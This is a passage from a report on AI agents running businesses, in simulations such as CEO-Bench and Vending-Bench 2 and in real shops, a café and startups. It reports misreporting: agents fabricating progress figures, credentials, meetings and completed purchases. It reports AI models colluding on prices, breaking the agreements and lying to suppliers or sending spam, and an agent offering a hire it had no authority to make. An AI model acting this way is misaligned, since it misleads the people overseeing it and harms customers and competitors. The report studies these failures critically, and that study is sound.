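In an early test in 2024, Hamza Mudassir and colleagues at the University of Cambridge put OpenAI's GPT-4o in charge of a simulated car maker and compared it with students and bank executives. They reported in the *Harvard Business Review* that GPT-4o did better on most measures, but the simulated board dismissed it sooner than it dismissed the best students, because GPT-4o handled sudden shocks such as a pandemic badly. GPT-4o is now a very old model, but changing conditions are still a main source of difficulty in newer simulations.

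### A software company for 500 days

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) describes a detailed simulation built at Princeton University. An AI system runs NovaMind, a fictional seller of subscription software, for 500 simulated days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the AI system's score is the company's cash at the end. If cash falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run stops.

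The system has 34 tools for tasks such as setting prices, buying advertising, funding product development and negotiating with large customers. It also has a company database with 19 tables. It works by writing and running programs, and can take any number of steps before moving on to the next week.

The customers belong to 26 groups with different needs and budgets. Each customer has a maximum price and requires higher quality as the price rises. They subscribe if the product seems good enough for its price. When a bill is due, they cancel if no plan is still good enough. The AI system never sees these limits, so it has to infer them from sales, cancellations, support records and a simulated social network, where upset customers are more likely to post than satisfied ones.

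The number of new prospects is also hard to interpret, because it depends on many things multiplied together:

expected prospects per day = reputation × room left in the market × season × economy × reaction to the company's posts × temporary surges × (advertising + word of mouth)

If the company expects 25 prospects a day, and then its reputation falls by 20% and the economic factor by 10%, the expected number drops to 25 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 18. Over a week that is 126 prospects instead of 175, a drop far larger than the usual random variation of about 13. A week of data is enough for the system to detect a change, but not to determine whether the product, the economy or the advertising caused it.

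The company bears costs immediately but sees the benefits later, and a similar delay misled the players in Sterman's beer game. In its best run, Claude Fable 5 let its cash fall to about $626,000 by day 30 and finished with $12.6 million. This was the most profitable run by any model in the study, but it would have looked poor after the first month. A rival also periodically raises the quality that customers expect, and it catches up faster with general product improvements than with improvements made for one customer group.

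At the start of each simulated week, Chen and colleagues' software clears the model's record of its past actions, leaving only its instructions and a file of its own notes. The model can look up old data, but it retains lessons from earlier weeks only if it wrote them down. A human chief executive would develop a feel for the market that she couldn't put in notes. The models have whatever judgment they acquired in training, but they can't build up tacit knowledge of the company they run.

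### Results as of July 2026

Chen and colleagues ran each of 16 models three times and ranked them by their best run. The July 2026 version of their paper includes these results:

| System | Cash at the end of the best run | Bankruptcies in three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule without AI | $15.8 million | not applicable |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 |
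| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $71,000 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,000 | 2 |
| Grok 4.20 | bankrupt | 3 |

Only the top three models made money. Nine others finished their best run with less than the $1 million they started with, and four went bankrupt in every run. Chen and colleagues loosely estimate that an ideal strategy could have earned about $2.2 billion.

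Ranking systems by the best of three runs favors erratic ones, although the owners of a real company get only one run. If a system makes $10 million one time in three and otherwise goes bankrupt, the probability that its best of three runs will show $10 million is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%, but its average result is only $3.3 million. GPT-5.6 Sol's results were similar. Two of its runs ended in bankruptcy around day 190, which brings its average down to about $3.8 million.

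Three runs are also too few for a stable ranking. According to The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*, an earlier version of the paper reported results of $47.15 million for Fable 5, $27.8 million for Opus 4.8 and $21.3 million for GPT-5.5, all higher than the fixed rule's. In the July version, GPT-5.5's result was $33,000 and no model beat the rule, whose result had not changed. All the July runs used the same random seed, which determines the simulator's chance events, so they may not show how the models would do in a different market.

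The software around a model also makes a large difference. The main results come from a minimal program that lets the model run commands and edit files. Chen and colleagues also tried Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the coding tools made by the two models' developers. Both models took fewer steps per simulated day and earned less. The researchers suspect the tools' instructions, which were written for software engineering, caused this.

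The comparison includes no human players, so it can't show whether a good manager would have done better. *Can current AI systems actually run a business?*, by the developers of another business game, reports that the best agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 reached less than 10% of human performance, even with full documentation and a chance to practice. But GPT-5 is more than a year old. Neither these results nor the July ones include newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which may do considerably better.

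### A fixed rule that had 24 attempts

The simple rule that beat every model set fixed prices of $12, $25 and $55 for three subscription plans. It spent $6,000 a day on improving the product for a single customer group and, from day 20, $750 a day on advertising to that group. It stopped this spending if cash fell to $100,000, and adjusted computing capacity to recent use.

This doesn't show that simple rules run companies better than AI systems. Chen and colleagues tried 24 combinations of prices, target groups, spending levels and cash limits, and reported the best one. Each trial ran for the full 500 days with the same random seed as the models' runs. The rule also chose its advertising channel from the simulator's own table of which channels work for each group, while the models had to work this out from sales.

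The people who chose the rule could draw on 12,000 days of results from the same company, while each model started with no memory of earlier runs. A model could experiment during its 500 days, but a failed experiment cost money and could damage the company's reputation. The equal weights that Dawes recommended were also a simple rule, but they didn't need to be tuned on earlier results.

The best of many attempts also benefits more from luck than the best of a few. If 24 settings differed only by chance, the best would on average be about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.8 for the best of three. Testing the winning rule on new random seeds would show how much of its $15.8 million depended on this seed. A fairer contest would also give each model 24 attempts and let it keep its notes.

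Even so, the result supports the view that feedback can make up for a lack of sophistication. A crude policy chosen after many complete trials did better than elaborate analysis with a single trial, although part of the policy's advantage came from the table of advertising channels. Managers, like the models, get only one trial, because no company can repeat the same 500 days. An AI developer with a good simulator could run many trials, as the researchers did.

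### Strategies and the end of the game

Claude Opus 4.7 reacted to trouble by spending less and waiting, which preserved a little cash but never built a business. Fable 5 kept revising its plans until the final weeks. It put 88% of its development money into improvements for particular customer groups, compared with 97% for the fixed rule, 51% for Opus 4.8, 25% for Qwen 3.7 Max and 11% for Grok 4.20. This fits how the simulated rival copies, but a comparison of a few models can't establish that targeting caused the profits.

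GPT-5.6 Sol gained customers faster than the other leading models, then wound the business down and had no customers left by day 420. Opus 4.8 also ran out of customers, around the middle of its best run. Fable 5 kept its customers, but a forecasting program it wrote on day 469 assumed that weekly spending on operations would fall from $35,000 to $7,000 by the last week. Cutting spending that far makes sense for a company that ends on day 500, but it would wreck one meant to continue.

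A developer who trained a system on this score would reward it for running companies down before a deadline. Adding the value of the remaining customers to the score would help, but estimating what those customers will be worth itself requires managerial judgment.

An advantage of grading by cash when testing tacit judgment is that the system needn't explain its decisions. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) describes a different test, also called CEO-BENCH, in which models reallocate resources in 13 scenarios at seven invented companies and fixed rules grade the answers. The researchers acknowledge that these rules may misjudge a sound plan if the model states its reasons poorly. Many good managers would also have trouble stating their reasons on this test.

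### Vending machines, price agreements and lies

*Vending-Bench 2*, from the AI safety company Andon Labs, is a simpler simulation in which an AI system runs a vending machine for a simulated year, ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers by message. The original version tested whether a model could keep a small business going for a long time without losing track of it. The second added complications such as adversarial suppliers and delays, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

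In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led the ranking, turning $500 into an average of $15,515 over five runs. Claude Opus 5 came second with $11,182. Some models that did well here did badly in CEO-Bench, and the other way round:

| Model | Vending-Bench 2, average of five runs from $500 | CEO-Bench, best of three runs from $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $71,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | $11.3 million |
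| GLM-5.2 | sixth place, below $9,047 | $54,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | about $5,700 | $12.6 million |

Fable 5 did best of these four models in CEO-Bench and worst in Vending-Bench 2. The scoring differs and four models is a very small sample, so the contrast could be partly chance. It may also reflect a difference between the businesses. Chen and colleagues point out that a vending business can grow steadily once the system has found good suppliers and products, whereas NovaMind has to invest heavily before it earns much. Opus 4.7's caution may suit the vending business but ruin NovaMind.

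Andon Labs has also had models compete. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival machines on a busy San Francisco street and could email one another under pseudonyms. The models began to coordinate prices, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Opus 5 entered price-fixing agreements while secretly cutting its own prices, broke 11 agreements in all, and lied to suppliers.

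Both reports give Opus 5's result in this competition as $11,182, but that is also its average on the ordinary Vending-Bench 2 ranking. The figure may come from that test instead, so it is unclear how much of the money came from cheating.

The conduct matters regardless of how much it earned, because agreeing on prices with a competitor is illegal in the United States and many other countries. The score included no penalty for it. If a developer used the final balance as a reward in training, any lie that raised the balance would become more likely. A simulator can also make lying more profitable than it is in reality. Chen and colleagues criticize Vending-Bench because a language model plays the suppliers and can reward promises that no real supplier would believe. In their own simulation, fixed formulas determine most outcomes, so persuasion is less likely to win a discount.

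### Choosing research experiments

Some work that depends on tacit judgment gives much faster feedback than running a company. AI researchers use the term *research taste* for the ability to pick interesting problems, design good experiments and interpret the results. Experienced researchers often find it hard to explain why one experiment looks more promising than another, and students tend to learn research taste by working alongside them.

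*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI systems design and interpret experiments on problems someone else has chosen. It has eight tasks from AI research, such as selecting training data for a language model. The system under test describes an experiment in words, a separate AI programmer carries it out, and the system reads the results and proposes the next one. The system can use one high-end chip for up to 40 hours.

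Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts had the same AI programmer and the same limits, but no AI help with designing experiments. At least two tried each task, and the best attempt on each became the standard. The main measure is

efficiency = chip hours the expert needed / chip hours the AI system needed for the same score

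Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, which means it would take about 17 hours to reach a score that took the best expert 40. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results varied greatly between the eight tasks, one of which Opus 5.5 refused. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores, relative to the experts', have doubled only about every 15 months. The rates can differ this much because progress on a research problem often slows late in a run, so a system that chooses slightly better experiments can reach the expert's final score much sooner without going far beyond it.

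The AI systems had weaknesses that would matter in a company. The best experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance. An executive with the same habit might promote a manager after one good year. None of the 540 official submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, but neither did the experts' submissions.

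Two further experiments tested how much the systems relied on quick feedback. In the main test, a system could get each attempt scored, usually in under ten minutes. For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld these scores and did not tell the systems how they would calculate the final score. Claude Opus 5's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, these drops could be due to chance. The comparison is also unfair to the models because the experts had worked with scores.

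In the other test, models had to predict the results of 1,173 experiments without running them. A simple guess is that each experiment will score the same as the one before. Even the best possible prediction would be wrong by the amount that results vary when someone repeats an experiment. The models' error was about halfway between these two. This task is closer to a manager's problem, because the head of operations has to judge what cancelling would do without being able to try it.

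Other tests of taste compare a model's choices with experts' instead of measuring results. In TASTE, Anthropic's collection of 92 pairs of research proposals, the model has to pick the better proposal in each pair. Anthropic looked for cases on which people agree, and estimates that human researchers agree with its answer key 77% of the time. A similar test for managers would have to drop many of the decisions that most need judgment, because good managers disagree about them.

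A model's habits can also look like judgment in such tests. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) presents 502 two-choice questions and notes that many models change their answers when the options are swapped. It therefore counts an answer as correct only if the model gets it right in both orders. Under this rule, a model that always picks the first option scores zero instead of 50%, and one that guesses at random scores about 25%.

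TasteVal is good evidence that AI systems can match experts at a skill that experts struggle to describe, at least where the systems can test their ideas quickly. The most similar management work is probably testing prices, advertisements or web pages. Deciding whether to cancel a late project is much less similar.

### From a simulator to a real company

A system trained in a simulator might learn habits that are useful anywhere, such as checking how customers respond to a small price change before making a large one. It might also learn facts that are true only in the simulator. CEO-Bench's negotiations with large customers show how this could happen. A customer's counteroffers follow the formula

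counteroffer on turn r = M − γʳ × (M − fM)

where M is the most the customer would pay, f is the share of M in the first counteroffer, and γ determines how quickly the customer gives way. With M = $100, f = 0.6 and γ = 0.5, the offers are $60, $80, $90 and $95. After the third offer, a system that has noticed the halving steps can work out that the limit is $100. Real buyers don't follow this formula, and some would walk away from a seller who kept pushing.

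Developers could make such shortcuts less useful by changing the numbers, and even the formulas, from one run to the next. The system would then have to find out how each market works, as a new executive does. But every version would still contain only what its designers had thought of. CEO-Bench treats the product as a single quality score and leaves out security, fundraising and legal compliance. None of its tools involves hiring or managing staff, so the system can't learn from an informal conversation that an engineer is leaving. Its hidden facts mostly leave traces in the data, which makes them easier to discover than much of what managers need to know.

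People's skill in an artificial setting seems to carry over to real work to some extent. The managers who did better in Weidmann and colleagues' laboratory teams also received more promotions at work. AI systems rank differently on Vending-Bench 2 and CEO-Bench, which is a reason to doubt that their skill carries over too. A skill that doesn't carry over from one simulator to another is unlikely to carry over to a real company.

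A direct test would train a system in a simulator and then compare it, in real businesses, with a copy that lacked that training. The available trials used models as their developers released them, so they show only whether models that do well in simulations also do well outside them. *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, from Bottleneck Labs, describes a trial in which GPT-5.6 Sol, second among the models in CEO-Bench, ran a real phone app for 24 hours. The app gained five users and no new revenue, and the bank balance fell from $350 to $250.50. The startup also reports that the agent lied and sent spam, so the bad conduct seen in simulations appeared in a real business without the profits.

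Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, tried something similar on a larger scale in *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real online businesses with $1,000 apiece. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that all 15 had lost money after 77 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89 per business, but it spent little on advertising and sold nothing.

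These trials were too short to show much. Fable 5's most successful simulated company had lost more than a third of its money after 30 days, so a loss after three days is weak evidence that a business would have failed. Longer trials, such as the shop Anthropic has had its Claude models run, are more informative.

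## AI systems running real businesses

The shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office was open by March 2025, so its operators have had time to find mistakes, change something and watch what happened next. Other companies have since put AI agents in charge of a boutique, a café and a few software businesses. Most of these ventures have lost money. A loss alone is weak evidence about an agent's judgment, because a bad decision can have at least four causes:

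- *Missing local knowledge.* Nobody has told the agent some fact about this particular business, such as that the kitchen has no stove.
- *Poor memory.* The agent had the fact and lost it.
- *Weak tools.* The agent can't look something up, or can't carry out what it has decided.
- *Poor judgment.* The agent has the facts and the means, and still chooses badly.

An AI system may run a business badly because it lacks information, forgets things or has clumsy tools, and better briefing and software can fix those problems. Only mistakes caused by poor judgment are direct evidence of whether the system has learned to manage.

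### A shopkeeper trained to please

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a collaboration with Andon Labs, describes the first month or so of a shop run by an AI agent. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator and some baskets of snacks. The agent, nicknamed Claudius and running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, nearly all Anthropic staff, on the chat service Slack. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves for an hourly fee. Claudius was told to make a profit and warned that it would be bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

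Claudius found suppliers quickly, even for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, and refused requests for harmful goods. It was much worse with money:

| What Claudius did | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and sold them at a loss | Weak tools, and poor judgment in not checking |
| Told customers to pay into an account that did not exist | Poor memory, with an invented detail filling the gap |
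| Let an offer of $100 pass for six cans of a soft drink that costs $15 online | Poor judgment |
| Charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where it was free | Missing local knowledge, then poor judgment, since it kept the price after a customer pointed this out |
| Announced the end of discount codes, then offered them again within days | Poor memory, and a readiness to agree with whoever was asking |

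The shop lost money, and its steepest loss came from the metal cubes. Anthropic thinks better tools and instructions would have prevented many of the errors, but it also suspects that training Claude as a helpful assistant made it too quick to say yes. Human grading would naturally have this effect, because people who grade a chatbot's answers are in the customer's position and have little reason to reward it for refusing them a discount, even though shopkeepers often have to refuse customers.

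Claudius also invented events. On March 31 it described a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, and the next day it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. It then recorded in its notes a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place. Anthropic could not explain what caused this.

### What changed in the second phase

A second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), describes a better-run shop. Anthropic moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It also gave Claudius software for tracking customers and orders, a stock list that always showed what Claudius had paid for each item, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and payment links so customers could pay before Claudius ordered.

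Forcing Claudius to follow a procedure was among the most useful changes. Before answering a request for a new product, it had to research the price and delivery time. Prices went up and waits got longer, but both were now realistic. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the shop expanded to New York and London, but Anthropic concedes that the shop could not yet reliably make a profit on its most popular items.

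Anthropic upgraded the model, the tools and the instructions over the same months, so nobody can say how much each change contributed. Part of the improvement at Anthropic may also have come from staff growing tired of haggling. When Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try, they talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

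People also did most of the learning. Staff at Anthropic and Andon Labs noticed what kept going wrong, worked out a rule and wrote it into the instructions. The Indian weaving firms improved in much the same way. Anthropic did not train a model on the shop's results. The shop is good evidence that checklists help an AI shopkeeper, but it does not show whether an agent could acquire the judgment that no checklist contains.

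### An AI boss for the AI shopkeeper

Anthropic also gave Claudius a superior, an AI "CEO" called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and whose approval was required for financial decisions. After Anthropic added Seymour, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. Seymour refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many, or roughly 89% of the total.

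Seymour, the AI CEO, also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which can cost more than the discounts they replaced. If the shop buys an item for $6 and sells it for $10, a 20% discount still leaves a $2 profit, while a full refund to a customer who keeps the item leaves a $6 loss. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have started making money despite its CEO. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. In a more businesslike message, Seymour calculated the gap between $2,649.20 in sales and a $15,000 target as $12,287.25, which is about $64 too low.

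Anthropic's explanation is that Seymour and Claudius were the same model, so they had the same blind spots. In the best example, an engineer asked Claudius to agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Seymour supported the idea and drafted terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents. Then a colleague pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also tried to hire a staff member as a security guard, though it had no authority to hire and the $10 an hour it offered was well below California's minimum wage.

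Claude could probably have stated both laws if asked, but it did not sense that a casual request had become a legal question. Ryle's regress predicts this failure, and adding a second copy of the same system is unlikely to fix it. A third agent, Clothius, which designed T-shirts and other merchandise, was more useful than the CEO. Anthropic thinks this was partly because Clothius had a separate job, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drink.

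### A boutique and a café with human staff

Andon Labs later opened businesses with more to manage. In San Francisco it signed a three-year lease on a store, Andon Market, and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and instructions to make a profit. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the brand, stock, prices and opening hours. The store opened in April 2026, selling books, games and candles. The title of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) suggests that Luna overstocked the candles. After 13 days, *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, reported growing revenue, deals with local artists and a new book club. It also predicted that novelty would bring each customer in only once.

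By September the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, and sales were far below the fees for running the AI model, according to the SFGate reporter quoted by Slashdot. The true loss is probably larger than $40,000, because five months of rent in San Francisco and wages for two full-time workers would normally cost more than that. This suggests that the balance leaves out some of the store's costs.

Andon Labs' Stockholm café, run by an agent called Mona on Google's Gemini, opened on April 18. Within weeks it had sold more than $5,700 worth of food and drink, but less than $5,000 remained of its budget of over $21,000, much of which had gone on one-time setup costs, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026). It was then drawing an estimated 50 to 80 customers a day, Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe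 Experiment* (2026) reports. By November it was making fewer than 10 sales on most days. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, adds that on many days Mona cost as much to run as the café took in, or more.

*Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins for a café with a handful of staff. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs attributed this to limited memory, because once an earlier order dropped out of the text the model could process at one time, the model could no longer take it into account. Sterman's beer players made much the same mistake for a different reason, since they ignored what was already on order. A running list of open orders would help in both cases.

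Mona, the AI running a café in Stockholm, ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, a mistake that memory doesn't explain. When the staff objected, it suggested using a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. Mona also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for the sandwiches because fresh ones spoiled too fast. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes both examples from Andon Labs' account. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame. The missing stove was local knowledge that someone could have stated in a sentence. The tomatoes look more like poor judgment, since canned tomatoes solve the spoilage problem but ruin the sandwich.

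Andon Labs also tested an agent called Vendo on about 25 journalists at *Fortune*, who asked it to buy supplies for a conference. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that it rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead, so it was harder to fool than Claudius had been. But when it had dozens of requests at once, it lost track of several orders and marked items as bought when they weren't. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods only just arrived in time.

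### Hiring and firing

Andon Labs' agents can do much of the paperwork of hiring. For the café, the lead agent posted job advertisements, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers, according to Lichtenberg. The café also passed an inspection by Sweden's labor protection authorities. In San Francisco, Andon Labs is the legal employer of everyone in the store and guarantees their pay.

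Managing people after hiring them has gone less smoothly. One of Luna's employees was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna gave the worker warnings and extra training but took no further action. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out. Co-founder Lukas Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

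Memory explains why Luna didn't apply the policy, but it hardly explains why Luna needed one, since a person who watched a colleague arrive late three days out of four would not have to look up a rule. An AI acts as an executive if its choices take effect when nobody steps in. By that test, Luna was an executive when it set prices but only an adviser when it dismissed someone. A headline saying that an AI fired a worker leaves out the people who prompted the decision, checked it and carried it out.

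A clerk told *IEEE Spectrum*, in an interview that Slashdot quotes, that it was "almost like I'm running the store" alongside an AI with a checklist. Luna kept asking him to pick up a loose coaster that was really an electrical cover built into the floor. He sometimes ignored its instructions to check something in the back because he didn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. He still called Luna a decent manager and praised its flexibility about time off. The store was working partly because the clerk knew which instructions to ignore, and Luna's records may not show that.

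### What one shop can show

A single business with no comparison group can show that something is possible. Mona found staff and obtained a permit for outdoor seating, so an AI agent can do these things, at least with Andon Labs' support. One case can also show that something went wrong, as it did with the gloves, and how it happened if the logs are good.

The losses are much harder to interpret, because new shops often lose money under human managers too. Suppose 60% of new cafés run by people lose money in their first half-year, and one wants to know whether AI-run cafés do worse, with 90% losing money. One AI-run café that loses money raises the odds of this by a factor of only

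0.9/0.6 = 1.5

The boutique's loss adds less than another factor of 1.5, because the same company chose both sites, set up both agents and attracted the same kind of curious visitor. A proper comparison would need several similar shops with the same budget and rent, randomly assigned to be run by people or AI agents.

Andon Labs also has a commercial interest in what it reports, since it now offers a platform on which other companies can hand their operations to AI agents. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, sees no clear purpose for the store except as marketing for the company. Petersson told *Fortune* that people could hardly run the vending machine any better, but he gave no comparison with a human operator. Andon Labs has been frank about failures, though, and his co-founder Backlund is more persuasive in *When an AI agent opens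 a new store*. He says that Luna can do each task individually but that making a profit may need "a strategic element", which is close to what this report means by managerial judgment.

### A startup whose staff made things up

The journalist Evan Ratliff staffed his startup, HurumoAI, with AI agents and described it in his podcast *Shell Game*. He and an agent named Kyle shared the job of chief executive, and four other agents ran technology, sales and personnel. *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) summarizes what happened. The evidence is mainly Ratliff's own account, and his startup was developing an AI app and looking for investors.

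Ash, the head of technology, reported in detail that the app's performance on phones had improved by 40%, although nobody had done any development work. Kyle invented a Stanford degree and an investment of more than a million dollars. Ratliff estimated that about a tenth of what the agents told him was made up. If false reports occur at random, a decision based on ten reports has a 65% chance of relying on at least one false one (1 − 0.9¹⁰). As the only human executive, Ratliff had to check everything, which gave him more work.

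Once an agent had invented something, it stayed in the agent's memory, and the agent later recalled it as true. This probably happens because such an agent keeps notes and reads the relevant ones back in before it acts. A note that performance rose by 40% looks the same whether it came from a test or was invented, so the agent builds on it, and each new message that repeats the claim makes it look better supported. Claudius's imaginary security meeting and Vendo's imaginary purchases entered their notes in the same way. Storing the evidence with every note, such as a test result or a receipt, would make invented entries easier to catch.

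Because of this kind of memory failure, workplace records sold by a company like HurumoAI would contain fluent, detailed progress reports about work that never happened. A system trained on those records could learn to write similar false reports.

Other failures had different causes. The agents forgot tasks they had given a human intern, and one agent fired her by voicemail and then messaged her as if she still worked there. When Ratliff joked about a company retreat, the agents exchanged more than 150 messages planning it and spent $30 in fees before he stopped them. A human colleague would have known he was joking, using the collective kind of local knowledge that Collins describes. The agents also rarely kept working unless a person prompted them, which may be a limit of the tools as much as of the models.

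With a lot of structure, they produced a working prototype within three months. The app had some users but no revenue when Rock-Torcivia wrote in May 2026. The intern also said she felt less judged sharing ideas with the agents than she would have with people. She was the only intern, but if others feel the same, staff might tell an AI manager things they would keep from a human one.

### Skyfall's three software businesses

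Skyfall AI, a startup in San Francisco and Toronto, has the most ambitious claims and the least evidence that anyone else can check. In July 2026 it planned to buy a small software or e-commerce business for up to $1 million, let its AI run it, and double the revenue within six months. People would keep only legal duties such as signing documents, setting up bank accounts and filing taxes, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026). On November 9 Skyfall AI announced that it had bought three businesses and was running them on a system called Steve. Its own figures are as follows:

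| Business | Time under Steve | What Skyfall reports |
|---|---|---|
| One | Over two months | Monthly revenue up 2.3 times in the last quarter |
| Two | Over two months | Revenue stable after five years of decline, and new customers arriving |
| Three | One week | Nothing yet |

The announcement gives no names, dollar amounts, profits or advertising costs. The 2.3-fold revenue growth also covers a quarter, which may be longer than Steve had been in charge. If growth was even, revenue rose 32% a month, or by a factor of 1.74 over two months. The second business had recently gone through a period with no new paying users, so some recovery was likely under any attentive owner. Skyfall promised public dashboards for each business under an anonymous name, which would help, but a fair test would also track similar businesses that had just gained a new human owner.

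Steve's design is closer to practice with feedback than anything at Andon Labs. It includes a small program that represents how customers, revenue and costs affect one another. Steve uses it to forecast an action's effects, then compares the forecast with the result and revises the program and its own instructions. Skyfall says it improved customer emails this way, by testing several versions and keeping the best. Email tests suit this method because they produce results within days. Skyfall also describes a failure in which two agents kept handing a website update back to each other. One of them lacked the access to publish it, and having no one to settle the matter made the problem worse.

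People keep more control than the July plan implied. The owner sets the direction, the permissions and the goals, and makes what Skyfall calls business-critical decisions. For everything else, a set of rules sorts each proposed action into one of four levels: do it, do it and tell the owner, ask first, or don't do it. For example, an owner might let Steve issue refunds of up to $30 as an AI executive but require approval for anything larger, where Steve would be only an adviser.

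UNLEASH's *The AI CEO experiment is testing the wrong thing* (2026) argues that a business this small has hardly any organization to manage. It says a chief executive's main work is getting hundreds of people to understand a decision and act on it, and revenue doesn't measure whether they have. This seems right about Skyfall's experiment. Success would be good evidence about pricing, marketing and support in small software companies, but almost none about managing people, such as the head of operations' problem with her engineer and her project lead. Andon Labs' store, which has a handful of staff, has already provided more evidence about that.

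### Recent models on real professional work

Several of these businesses ran on older models, so their errors may overstate the weaknesses of current ones. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own staff's work. No model reached the level Epoch expects of an employee on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. Graders scored the work by hand and gave Claude Fable 5.2 an average of 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score almost the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

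In research tasks, the models mostly fell short on judgment. They recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble telling which findings were important. Missing local knowledge may also have contributed, because a finding's importance depends on what Epoch's readers already know, which takes a new employee months to learn. In TasteVal, by contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than experts did, but it usually received a score within minutes. Ordinary research work provides no such feedback to show a model that its first draft is not good enough.

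The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. This is the most worrying of Epoch's findings for a company that plans to have one AI agent check another, and it fits what happened when Seymour Cash supervised Claudius.

### Dozens of agents under one researcher

Ratliff could not get five agents to plan their work without their inventing some of it, but large teams of agents can work well together on some tasks. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that one researcher directed dozens of agents that took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The known proof of the theorem is extremely long.

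Better models explain part of the difference, but the kind of work probably matters as much. A long proof divides into smaller statements, each exact enough for an agent to work on without knowing much about the others. A program then checks every step and immediately catches any false report that a statement has been proved, so the report can't stay in the team's shared memory. The researcher also doesn't have to read everything, as Ratliff had to.

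A business could use part of this method by accepting progress reports only with evidence attached. This rule would have exposed Ash's claim of a 40% improvement and Vendo's missing orders. On the billing project, the business could confirm which features pass their tests, but no program can check whether the largest customer would forgive a cancellation a month before renewal.

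## Oversight when AI systems make an organization's decisions

A person has to check any decision that a program can't. A supervisor can state in advance what good work is, grade the work afterwards, or audit how it was done. All three methods depend on someone being able to describe good judgment. If nobody can describe it fully, the instructions will have gaps, a rubric will cover only what its writer could state, and an auditor may find every required step documented but still not know whether the decision was wise.

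### A supplier change, from March to November

Suppose a company that makes office coffee machines puts an AI executive in charge of purchasing, but a human head of purchasing must approve large changes. The company spends $2 million a year on valves. In March the AI executive proposes moving all the orders to a supplier that charges 12% less, which would save $240,000 a year, and the head of purchasing approves. In November the new valves begin to leak in customers' machines, and replacing them costs $900,000.

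| Date | What a reviewer could know | What a reviewer couldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| March | Prices, the supplier's accounts, the AI executive's stated reasons, and a one-week test that all 50 sample valves passed | How the valves hold up after months of use |
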